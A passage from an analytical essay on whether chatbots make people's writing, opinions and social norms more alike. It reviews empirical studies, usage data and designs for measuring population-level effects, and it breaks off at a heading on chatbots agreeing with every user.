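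The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group, on a scale up to 100. Access to one idea from the model raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. For context, they note that the unaided stories' scores spanned 8.10 points, but a range depends on the two most extreme stories. If the scores followed a bell curve, that range among 95 stories would imply a standard deviation of about 1.6, and the increases would correspond to *d* values of roughly 0.5 and 0.4. Offering five ideas instead of one did little to restore variety, perhaps because they all came from the same model.

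Later work has found the same pattern in other tasks, though not everywhere. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites similar results for collaborative writing and brainstorming, and concludes that the narrowing depends on when AI enters the creative process. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, finds more uniform work only "in some settings". Some of the largest figures describe models rather than people who use them. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays people wrote without AI help added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays GPT-4 wrote alone.

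These tasks have little to do with norms. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, came closer by choosing tasks in which culture matters. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without them. The researchers did not tell the model to favour any culture, but the first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

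With the assistant, essays became more alike among Indians (*d* = 0.26) and among Americans (*d* = 0.33). The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (*d* = 0.44). The reported *p*-values, all below 0.001, are too small. For example, the test of similarity between the two countries' essays treats 6,960 pairs as independent, but they come from only 118 writers, and each essay appears in at least 24 pairs.

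In a second test, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from an essay's embedding. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without the assistant and 83.5% for those written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, and always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%. The emails gave writers little reason to mention foods or festivals, so the assistant had apparently blurred a difference in how people ask a superior for a favour. How people make such requests is close to a contingent norm, although the result rests on one email per person.

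The convergence seems to have been mainly towards American writing. AI help moved Indians' essays further towards unaided American ones (*d* = 0.22) than it moved Americans' essays towards unaided Indian ones (*d* = 0.12). Part of this gap may be because Indians used more of the assistant's text, which made up 53% of their essays and 42% of the Americans'. The share of different words in the Indians' essays also rose to about the Americans' level, so individual essays became more varied even though the group's essays became more alike.

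Writing about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, one participant without AI help mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and four days of sweets. An essay written with AI help called the festival "a time filled with happiness and warmth", a description that would fit many other holidays.

Participants resisted some suggestions. The first public figure the assistant suggested to Indians was almost always Western, and none of them ended up writing about that figure. Among Indians, 54% of the 24 who wrote without the assistant chose an Indian figure, compared with 44% of the 36 who used it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The assistant therefore had a clearer effect on how people described their favourites than on which ones they chose.

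After writing, all participants filled in a questionnaire about values, and Agarwal and colleagues used it to confirm that Indians and Americans differed on eight of ten values. Comparing the answers of people who wrote with AI help and people who wrote without it would be a simple test of whether values had converged along with the prose.

### The spread of held opinions

The most direct test of whether beliefs become more alike is the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, in which opinions became slightly more varied after people talked with chatbots. The increase was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but not significantly larger than in the comparison group. The result is therefore better evidence against rapid narrowing of opinion than for widening.

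The study has two limits as a test of homogenisation. Hewitt and colleagues calculated the spread of opinions on each question without separating users by model. This probably matters little, since the six models had similar effects. The conversations also lasted only ten minutes on average. If a chatbot pulled opinions 5% of the way towards a common point each month, as in the earlier arithmetic, the change would be hard to detect after a single conversation.

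Human conversation can also make people more alike. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, people privately rated moral dilemmas before and after discussing them in a group without any AI. After the discussion, private ratings varied significantly less within groups, and the effect was large by a common standard. People who take a family quarrel to a chatbot instead of their friends may therefore end up agreeing less with those friends.

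People can become more alike within their own groups or across groups. Separate groups of friends can each reach agreement while the groups remain far apart. A shared chatbot could instead bring the groups closer together but leave more disagreement within each one. A single standard deviation for the whole population would not distinguish these changes.

### Words in scientific papers

Published text lets researchers study changes over years rather than the minutes or hours of an experiment. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths in the COVID pandemic. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line to 2024 and compared this expected frequency with the actual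 one. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had gone through a language model. To find a higher minimum, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained any word from a set. A set of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "insights", gave a minimum of 13.4%, and a set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, so they estimated that at least 13.5% of abstracts had gone through a language model.

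A trend based on two years is fragile, but applying the same method to earlier years provides a check. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point. The pandemic produced many excess words, but almost all related to content, such as "remdesivir". The 2024 excess words were almost all about style, and two thirds of those style words were verbs.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, reach a much higher figure. A paper that would have contained the word anyway adds nothing to the excess, so the simple gap misses it. If *p* is the expected share of papers with the word and *q* is the observed share, the share β of papers written with a model's help satisfies

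β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts instead of the expected 33%. Dividing that 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives an estimate that at least 25% of abstracts had a model's help. Using sets of words that nearly every assisted paper would contain, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of full papers that month showed signs of a model's help.

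Their study also shows that groups have become more alike. Before 2023, the marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from countries where most people are. By 2025, the two groups used them about equally often. This is strong evidence that a difference in how the groups write has shrunk, but only for a fixed list of 251 words that models favour. Neither study can distinguish words a model added from words authors picked up from models and used themselves, though both studies assume that the second effect is smaller.

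### Words in speech

Unscripted speech avoids that problem, because a speaker cannot paste in a phrase. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts that a program had classified as unscripted conversation. It identified words that ChatGPT uses unusually often by comparing human texts with versions that GPT models had edited.

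To estimate how often people would have said these words without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control for each one. This is a mixture of other words, weighted to match how the word's frequency changed over time before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any later gap in frequency between the word and its mixture is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. They matched words by past frequency rather than meaning because ChatGPT might have affected close synonyms too.

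In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It was 9% above in a sample of podcasts on all topics and 7% below in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more frequent in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date.

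Use of "delve" then fell. By the last six months of data, it was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample of all topics. The decline began around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o free and the public learned to recognise the word as typical of ChatGPT. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can change the words people use. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Random assignment makes the cause clear, but the experiment tested the effect only minutes after the game. Players in such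 a game also have good reason to adopt a partner's vocabulary.

### What vocabulary says about norms

When a word becomes more common, average usage shifts, but variety doesn't necessarily fall. Suppose speakers say "explore" 95% of the time and "delve" 5% of the time. Their word choice scores 1.22 on the Hill-Shannon scale, which Wright and colleagues used to measure the variety of claims. If "delve" doubles to 10%, the score rises to 1.38, which means more variety. Variety would start to fall only once "delve" had passed 50%. The podcast results show that models can influence how people speak, but they don't measure whether people are starting to speak more alike.

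Frequent use of a word also doesn't show that people consider it correct, which Liapis and Panagopoulos require of a norm. The clearest hint of such a norm in these data is the decline of "delve", a move away from the model's usage. People may have begun to avoid the word because it made them sound like ChatGPT, but this is uncertain because newer models also use it less. A speaker who says "meticulous" more often has picked up a habit from a chatbot, but we can't tell from that habit what the speaker thinks a son owes his father.

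### Language, perspective and reasoning

Sourati and colleagues make a much broader claim in the *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (2026) version of their article, which the journal labels as opinion. They argue that shared models narrow language, perspective and reasoning, and that these changes reinforce each other as people's writing becomes training data. The evidence is much stronger for some of these three effects than for others.

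Research cited by Sourati and colleagues gives direct evidence that models make writing more alike. When models polished Reddit posts, news articles, abstracts and personal essays, the texts became more similar in complexity and gave fewer clues to their authors' politics, personality, gender or age. The researchers ran those texts through the models themselves, but the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues and the biomedical papers show convergence when people choose what to keep from a model's output. Sourati and colleagues warn that polishing might also remove early signs of Alzheimer's disease, which can appear in a person's writing.

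The evidence on perspective mostly concerns the variety of models' own answers. The evidence cited for an effect on people comes from Jakesch and colleagues, who measured a change in average opinion rather than in spread. Another argument is that people who recall events together come to remember the same details, and that a model could have this effect on millions. This is an analogy with human groups, and the one large measurement of spread after conversations with chatbots found no narrowing.

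On reasoning, the article cites experiments in which people using ChatGPT produced more detailed but more similar ideas. The experiments measured the ideas themselves, not how people arrived at them. The article also cites a result that involved only a model: GPT-4o took four times as long to learn a classification rule with exceptions when it reasoned step by step. Separately, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study of 52,000 chess players by Riedl and Bogert. Feedback from AI analysis improved their play, but their opening moves became more alike. This shows convergence in real decisions, though the tools analysed chess games rather than giving advice in words, and some of the convergence may come from players learning to avoid weak openings.

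Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet followed people's reasoning over years of AI use. They also accept that some standardisation helps, for instance by protecting speakers of non-standard dialects from prejudice.

### When a person hears more and a population hears less

A chatbot can expose each user to more views while reducing the number held across the population. Suppose there are five views of what a son owes his father, and each person has heard only their own family's. If a chatbot presents the same three views to everyone, each person will have heard at least three. But if people come to rely on the chatbot alone, the other two views may disappear, leaving three. An experiment that asked users how many new arguments they had heard would measure the increase for each person but miss the loss across the population.

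Models can also bring in people who would otherwise go unheard. Holzwarth and colleagues note that models help researchers overcome language barriers. A Korean biologist whose poor English had kept their findings out of a journal could publish them with a model's help. That would add to the variety of research, even if the paper's prose sounded like everyone else's.

The design of the assistant may also affect how alike its users become. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes having people develop ideas with several different AI characters. Sourati and colleagues are more doubtful that this helps, because texts that models write under different personas are often still similar.

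Convergence can also be what people want. Hewitt and colleagues cite *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Tessler and colleagues. People can find common ground and still disagree. With a chatbot's help, a family might agree on a written plan for the father's care that records one sister's objection, and she could support the plan while still thinking it is wrong. To distinguish this from a real loss of variety in opinion, researchers would have to ask her privately what she believes before and after the family uses the chatbot, as well as whether she accepts the plan.

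## Measuring the effect in a whole population

A researcher can ask one sister in private whether she still disagrees with the family's plan, but measuring whether chatbots have changed what a whole country thinks about such plans is much harder. Researchers need to know how many people ask chatbots about contested norms, and what those people would think if they had not asked.

### How often people ask

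*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, none of which covers politics or morality. The closest is "relationships and personal reflection", which accounted for 1.9% of messages. People were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so 1.9% would be about 50 million a day.

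Norms probably come up more often than that. How-to advice accounted for another 8.5% of messages, and some of it may be about how to refuse a relative. In two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change their own text, and it could soften their wording unnoticed. Users asked for information or advice in about 49% of all messages, but many of those were factual questions, such as what the inflation rate was last year.

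*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its own chatbot, Claude, examined 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. It classed 44% as subjective, meaning that Claude's answer depended largely on interpretation rather than facts. Claude expressed some value in almost all of these, but the most common were helpfulness and professionalism, which few people dispute. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice. "Filial piety", the value behind the duty answer about the ageing father, was among the 3,307 values identified, most of which were very rare. These findings don't prove a slant, because few users may have asked about duties to parents.

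Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a narrower definition, counting only people who asked what they should do in their personal lives. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* looked at politics, which ranked 66th of 189 topics, next to home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
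| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages asking for how-to advice | 8.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude conversations classed as subjective | 44% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations seeking personal guidance | about 6% |
| *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* | US Claude conversations about politics | about 0.5% |

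A small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all the conversations in that sample. If someone has 200 conversations a year and each has a 0.7% chance of being about a relationship, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.993²⁰⁰ ≈ 75%

The true figure is probably lower, since some people ask about relationships again and again while others never do.

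Claude's users are also a small group. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults three times in March and April 2026, and between 3.0% and 4.4% said they had used Claude in the past week. If a model shifted all these users' opinions by a *d* of 0.14, as GPT-4o's history summaries did, and affected nobody else, the average American's opinion would shift by a *d* of only about 0.006.

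### Who controls the data

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the conversations, choose the categories and decide what to publish. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, gave their age as under 18, or were not logged in. They also excluded deleted conversations, and people may be most likely to delete those about embarrassing or painful subjects.

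Outsiders have some access. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers personal accounts up to September 2026, and Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Download data and methodology*, let anyone reuse the figures. But researchers could not add their own categories, such as one for family duty. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses of about 250,000 Claude conversations each for Stanford and Oxford. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the set-up first, and the company paid for the runs.

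Even full access to the conversations would not show their effect. Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Occasionally a user comes back and reports an effect. *Who's in Charge?* found people who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who never noticed any influence would not report it.

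### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers compare *n* people who got a slanted answer with *n* who did not. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2/n). To detect an effect four times out of five, it must be about 2.8 standard errors, as in the earlier calculation for variety, so

n ≈ 2 × 2.8²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the sample. People who never asked about the subject dilute the effect, which also raises the number needed.

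| Situation | *d* in the whole group | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone got the answer, and it moved them by 0.14 | 0.14 | 800 |
| Everyone got the answer, and it moved them by 0.02 | 0.02 | 39,000 |
| One in five got the answer, and it moved them by 0.14 | 0.028 | 20,000 |
| One in a hundred got the answer, and it moved them by 0.14 | 0.0014 | 8 million |

Two ordinary opinion polls of 1,000 people each, one taken before chatbots spread and one after, could reliably detect only a change of about 0.125 standard deviations or more. They would almost certainly miss a shift of 0.02.

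Researchers can reduce the number of people they need in two ways. If they also measure opinions beforehand, and the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, they need only 1 − 0.8² = 36% as many people, which reduces 39,000 to about 14,000. They can also recruit only people who have just asked about the subject, which removes the dilution from those who haven't, but they would then have to multiply the effect by the share of the population that asks to get the effect on the whole population.

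### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, or roughly a tenth of the world's adults, so there were many non-users to compare them with. But the two groups also differ in other ways. Chatterji and colleagues found that people under 26 sent nearly half of all adult users' messages, and a 22-year-old may think differently about ageing parents than an older person does, whether or not either uses a chatbot. If such differences leave a gap of 0.05 after every available adjustment, a true effect of 0.02 will look like 0.07. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

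Users also choose their model and their questions. Someone who already doubts that she owes her mother a weekly call is more likely to ask about it, so her doubt may have caused the conversation. Events can also affect both what people ask and what they believe. The share of Claude conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May 2026, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. Any correlation between those conversations and changes in opinion would partly reflect the campaign's effect.

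Non-users are affected too, because they talk to users and read what users write. This influence of treated people on untreated ones is called *interference*. Suppose half a population uses a chatbot and shifts by 0.10, and the other half picks up half of that shift from friends and colleagues. The population has shifted by 0.075 on average, but the difference between users and non-users is only 0.05. If non-users caught up completely, the difference would be zero, even though the whole population had shifted by 0.10.

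### Answers that change during the study

A study that lasts months also has to account for changes in the models. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They collected more than 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

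The team converted each answer into an embedding and measured how far it was from the average of the same model's answers to the same question. On three dates, some models' answers shifted and did not shift back. The shift on 2 October happened because OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with another. The team found no clear explanation for the shifts on 3 and 24 September, although several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic changed on 3 September. The models that shifted had no internet access, so they could not have been reacting to the news.

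Most of the changes were small. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted how voters would rate Kamala Harris and wrote that the figures reflected "a net unfavorable rating". A day later it referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". A reader would hardly notice this change of framing, but an opinion study would need to record changes like it.

Answers also depended on who the user claimed to be. Cen and colleagues added statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican" to the same questions, and the answers of every model they examined changed to some extent. When a self-described Democrat asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer described Republicans as often favouring market-based solutions. For a self-described Republican, its answer included lowering costs and increasing consumer choice among the party's priorities. If such tailoring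 moved Democrats 0.1 to the left and Republicans 0.1 to the right, the average in an evenly divided country would not change, but the gap between the two groups would grow by 0.2.

The distances between embeddings show that answers changed, but not whether they moved left or right. Cen and colleagues also used the developers' programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the chatbots, and the models are now old. Still, the method is affordable. The team spent about $33,500 of its own money, and Kulp quotes team member Chara Podimata as saying that researchers should repeat such a study at every US election. Without such records, nobody could later determine which answers a population had been reading.

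### Biased compared with what?

Researchers need to know what people would have thought without a chatbot before they can say it changed opinion. They also need a standard for what its answers should have been before they can call it *biased*. The two are easy to confuse because a single comparison text can serve as both.

Suppose researchers rate views about the ageing father from 0 (he should live independently) to 100 (his son should take him in), and a chatbot's typical answer comes out at 55. With invented figures for four possible baselines, the verdict changes each time:

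| Baseline | Its position | Verdict on the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An encyclopedia's account of elder care | 50 | Leans 5 points towards duty |
| The median citizen | 60 | Leans 5 points towards independence |
| Specialists in care for old people | 40 | Leans 15 points towards duty |
| A deliberative poll | 56 | Almost balanced |

The results of the studies described earlier differ in a similar way. Comparisons with Wikipedia and with American voters showed a liberal slant, while comparisons with climate-policy experts and deliberative polls were more favourable to the models. These studies used different models and topics, so their results might have differed even with the same baseline. But a critic and a defender of the same chatbot could each choose a baseline that supports their view.

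An encyclopedia is a reasonable baseline if people would otherwise have read one, though it may have its own slant. Experts are a good baseline for whether a fall is likely to injure a 78-year-old man, but they have no special authority on what his son owes him. A deliberative poll gives citizens time and information, but few such polls cover family life.

The median citizen is the baseline with the strongest democratic appeal, but a chatbot can shift it. If a chatbot at 70 on an opinion scale pulls the public from 50 to 60, the gap between them halves, and the chatbot appears less biased because it has influenced the public. Auditors can avoid this by fixing the baseline at a date before the chatbot spread, but they would then have to decide how long to keep that baseline, since public opinion also changes for good reasons.

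For contingent norms, I think it is better to report several baselines than to defend one. Researchers can estimate how far a chatbot moved people, and in which direction, without agreeing on which baseline represents where people ought to be.

### What Fox News did to elections

Economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan measured a slanted source's effect on a population in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). They studied Fox News, a conservative television channel that started in October 1996. Cable companies added it at different times, and by November 2000 it had reached about 20% of the towns in the study. Neighbouring towns with similar people therefore differed in whether residents could watch it.

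DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without Fox News. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the towns. If the share had risen by 4.0 points in towns with the channel and 3.5 points in towns without it, the estimated effect would be 0.5 points. The comparison would fail if cable companies had chosen towns that were already turning Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan checked earlier elections and, after allowing for the towns' populations and cable systems, found no sign of this.

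Using data from 9,256 towns, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. In an evenly split population, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.01 to 0.02. Even at the upper end, a survey would have needed at least 50,000 people per group to detect the effect reliably. DellaVigna and Kaplan could detect it because election returns count every voter in a town. They estimated that the effect amounted to about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election decided by 537 votes in Florida.

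They then asked how persuasive the channel had been to those who watched it. Their persuasion rate is, roughly,

persuasion rate = change in vote share / (change in audience share × share not already voting that way)

Suppose the channel's arrival added 10% of the town to its audience, and half the town would have voted Republican anyway. A 0.5-point Republican gain then means the channel persuaded 0.005/(0.10 × 0.5), or 10%, of the viewers who were open to persuasion. If the channel added only 5% of the town, the rate doubles to 20%. Published estimates range from 3% to 28%, depending on how the audience is measured. Estimates for chatbots would be at least as uncertain as long as so little is known about who asks them what.

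Comparing towns also addresses much of the interference. A viewer who persuaded a neighbour added to the town's total, so the estimate includes the spread of opinion within towns but not between them. The Fox News design is hard to copy for chatbots because a new model usually reaches every town in a country at once, and because there is no official count of how many people think a son should take his father in.

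### Designs that could work

A chatbot's provider could deliberately create the kind of differences that cable companies created by accident. When someone asks whether a parent should move in with them, the provider would randomly choose whether the answer puts independence first, puts duty first, or presents both side by side. Weeks later, an independent survey team would ask what the person believes, what they think others approve of, and what they did. The Facebook voting experiment showed that a platform can run a randomised test on millions of people and check the results against outside records.

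The main risk is that one framing makes people more willing to answer the survey, which would make the groups of respondents no longer comparable. Sample size would be less of a problem, even though the provider would have to assign about 785,000 people to each group to detect an effect of 0.02 if 5% of users answered.

To measure the effect on a population, the provider would have to randomise whole towns as well as individuals. In some towns, 80% of users might get the duty framing, and in others 20%. Comparing the opinions of people who never got the framing across the two sets of towns would show how far it spreads. If 100 people answer in each town, and opinions within a town correlate at just 0.01, the required sample roughly doubles to 78,000 people in about 780 towns for each group. Users with friends in other towns would still blur the comparison.

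Researchers can also withhold a product. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran an experiment with 19,857 people, paying randomly chosen Facebook users to leave the site for the six weeks before the US election. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) reports that leaving had close to zero effect on how polarised people's views on political issues were. The participants' friends stayed on Facebook, so the experiment measured the effect of one person leaving, not of a whole country leaving. A similar experiment with chatbots would have the same limit, and participants might switch to a rival chatbot. Withholding one feature, such as a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, would be easier to enforce but would answer a narrower question.

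Staggered releases would come closest to the Fox News study. If a provider introduced a new model in randomly chosen regions over six months, researchers could compare regions before and after each release. If the provider released it everywhere at once, they could only compare the whole population before and after. *Who's in Charge?* shows why that is not enough. Signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions became more common in feedback from Claude's users after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. But the mix of people who sent feedback may also have changed, and the study does not attribute the increase to the models.

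Outages and bans are nearly random for users, but most are too short to measure a chatbot's effect on norms. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after the data protection authority intervened. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around censorship. A change in norms would be harder to detect. In the earlier arithmetic, monthly pushes of 0.02, with nine tenths of the accumulated shift retained each month, built up to a shift of 0.2. A month without the chatbot would reduce this only to 0.18, and detecting that change would again take 39,000 people per group, even if nobody got around the ban.

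Researchers could follow a panel of volunteers for years. The volunteers would donate their chat logs and answer the same questions about norms every few months, so that researchers could see which framings came before which changes in their answers. But volunteers are unusual people, and they may ask a model different questions if they know someone will read them. Random assignment would help here too. Researchers could give some members a free subscription to one model and others a free subscription to another. If this changed the main model of only one member in five, the average effect would be a fifth of what it would be if everyone switched, and the study would need 25 times as many people to detect it.

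Of these designs, I would put most weight on random assignment by a provider, with whole towns in the experiment and outsiders running the surveys. A panel could start without any company's permission, but it would be more useful for learning how people's views develop than for measuring how far a population's views have shifted.

### Consent and privacy

People who ask whether to cut off a parent have not agreed to take part in an experiment on family norms. Providers already change such answers for everybody with each new model, and learn little from it. That seems a good reason not to forbid these experiments, but it does not justify hiding them. A provider could ask users in advance for general consent to comparisons of answers, and explain the details afterwards. It should only compare framings that independent reviewers consider acceptable, and leave out users who mention violence or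 a crisis. Testing political framings shortly before an election could also change its result.

The results could also be misused. A company that knew which framing shifts a norm most would know how to shift it on purpose. Publishing the plan and the results would at least let others see what the company had learned.

Privacy rules limit what researchers can link. *Who's in Charge?* analysed single conversations to protect users, so it could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. In the research by Chatterji and colleagues, no person read the messages, but the team matched about 130,000 ChatGPT users to public information about jobs and education. They used a *data clean room*, a system in which two parties can combine their records without seeing each other's. It released only results that covered at least 100 people. The same system could match conversation topics to survey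 answers, and 130,000 people would be enough for two groups of 39,000. Users might still object to a company linking their conversations to their survey answers.

### Attempts so far

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated how much chatbots have shifted a whole population's norms. The research on podcasts and biomedical papers comes closest in scale, but it measures word use, not norms. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated opinion shifts across a large network, but in a simulation.

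By a rough calculation, the shift in a population's average could vary widely, depending on how many people discuss a given norm with a chatbot. If the effect of 0.14 from the history summaries lasts and nobody passes it on, the average moves by 0.007 when 5% of adults discuss the norm with a chatbot, and by about 0.047 when a third do. Researchers would need some 320,000 people per group to detect the first shift and about 7,000 to detect the second. The usage data don't show which is closer to the truth, because they count messages and conversations rather than the people who have ever raised a subject.

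Companies have begun to ask users what happens after a conversation. Anthropic (2026) says it previously could not see Claude's impact outside users' sessions, and in April 2026 it launched a survey about how people think AI is changing their work and opportunities. It has also suggested interviewing people after they receive personal guidance. Interviewers could then learn whether the man moved his father in. They could not learn what he would have done without the chatbot unless some people, chosen at random, had received a different answer.

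## Competition, personalisation and attempts at neutrality

People can try to reduce a shared slant without first measuring it across a whole country. Rival companies could offer chatbots with the opposite slant, and chatbots could adapt to each user instead of pushing everyone in one direction. Developers could train their models to be even-handed, or governments could require it. All of this already happens to some extent, and each remedy has drawbacks.

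### What competition does to slanted newspapers

Economists worked out much of the theory for newspapers. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assume that readers want accurate news but dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. If all readers share a belief, rival newspapers slant towards it just as a single one would, and competition only lowers the price. If readers disagree, a single newspaper trying to sell to all of them stays near the middle, while two rivals divide the market and lean towards opposite extremes. Someone who read both could form a balanced account.

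Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2006 that papers may slant their news even if readers want nothing but accuracy. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim is true, and thinks a new paper is equally likely to be expert (and always right) or merely guessing. If the paper confirms the claim, the probability that it is expert rises from 50% to

0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

If the newspaper denies the claim, the probability falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. A newspaper that wants a good reputation therefore has a reason to tell readers what they already believe. This incentive weakens if readers later learn the truth, as they do with election results, and competition between independent owners can weaken it too. No later event will settle a moral question such as whether a son owed his father a room.

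Both models suggest that competition does least to challenge norms that most customers share. If nearly all of a chatbot's users assume that grown children and their parents should live apart, a rival company gains little by questioning that assumption. On divisive subjects, companies may cater to different groups, but a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can give each user a different answer at almost no extra cost, so one company can cater to opposing groups at once.

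### Chatbots built to lean the other way

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a 2025 test of seven chatbots. Five were mainstream, and two, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search, came from conservative social media companies. The researchers asked each chatbot every question from two political quizzes three times, in separate chats, and used its most common answer. The mainstream chatbots still leaned left, as in a similar test published in 2024, except that Grok had moved clearly to the right on one quiz. On the other, it came out as an "establishment liberal".

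In July 2025 Grok told a user that misinformation and disinformation were the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, called the response "idiotic" and released a new version the next day, which named low birth rates instead. In a 2010 study of American newspapers, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers' views explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained far less. That finding may not apply to chatbots, since one owner can change an answer for every user overnight.

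Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both quizzes, but it answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently across the three attempts and sometimes scrambled the words of its answers. Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its quiz answers put it on the left. The researchers think this is because it relies on Perplexity, a search service that draws on a wide range of websites.

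Such chatbots offset a shared slant only if enough people use them. Suppose the mainstream chatbots all shift their users' opinions by a *d* of 0.10, and one rival shifts its users equally far the other way. If 4% of people use the rival, the average shift falls only from 0.10 to 0.092. To cancel the shift, the rival would need half of all users or, with 4%, an effect 24 times as strong. In the surveys mentioned earlier, under 5% of American adults used Claude each week, even though it comes from one of the leading developers.

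Even if the opposing biases cancelled out fully, they would push the two halves of the population apart, as in the earlier example of answers tailored to each party. If conservatives chose the conservative chatbot and liberals the liberal one, this would widen the existing gap between them.

It is unclear whether companies gain more from taking sides or from avoiding them. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers. When the models took a more neutral stance, more users trusted them. But researchers at Brookings note that users also tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. Both findings can be true, because someone may trust a balanced answer more when asked to rate it and still return to the chatbot that agrees with them.

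### Agreeing with every user

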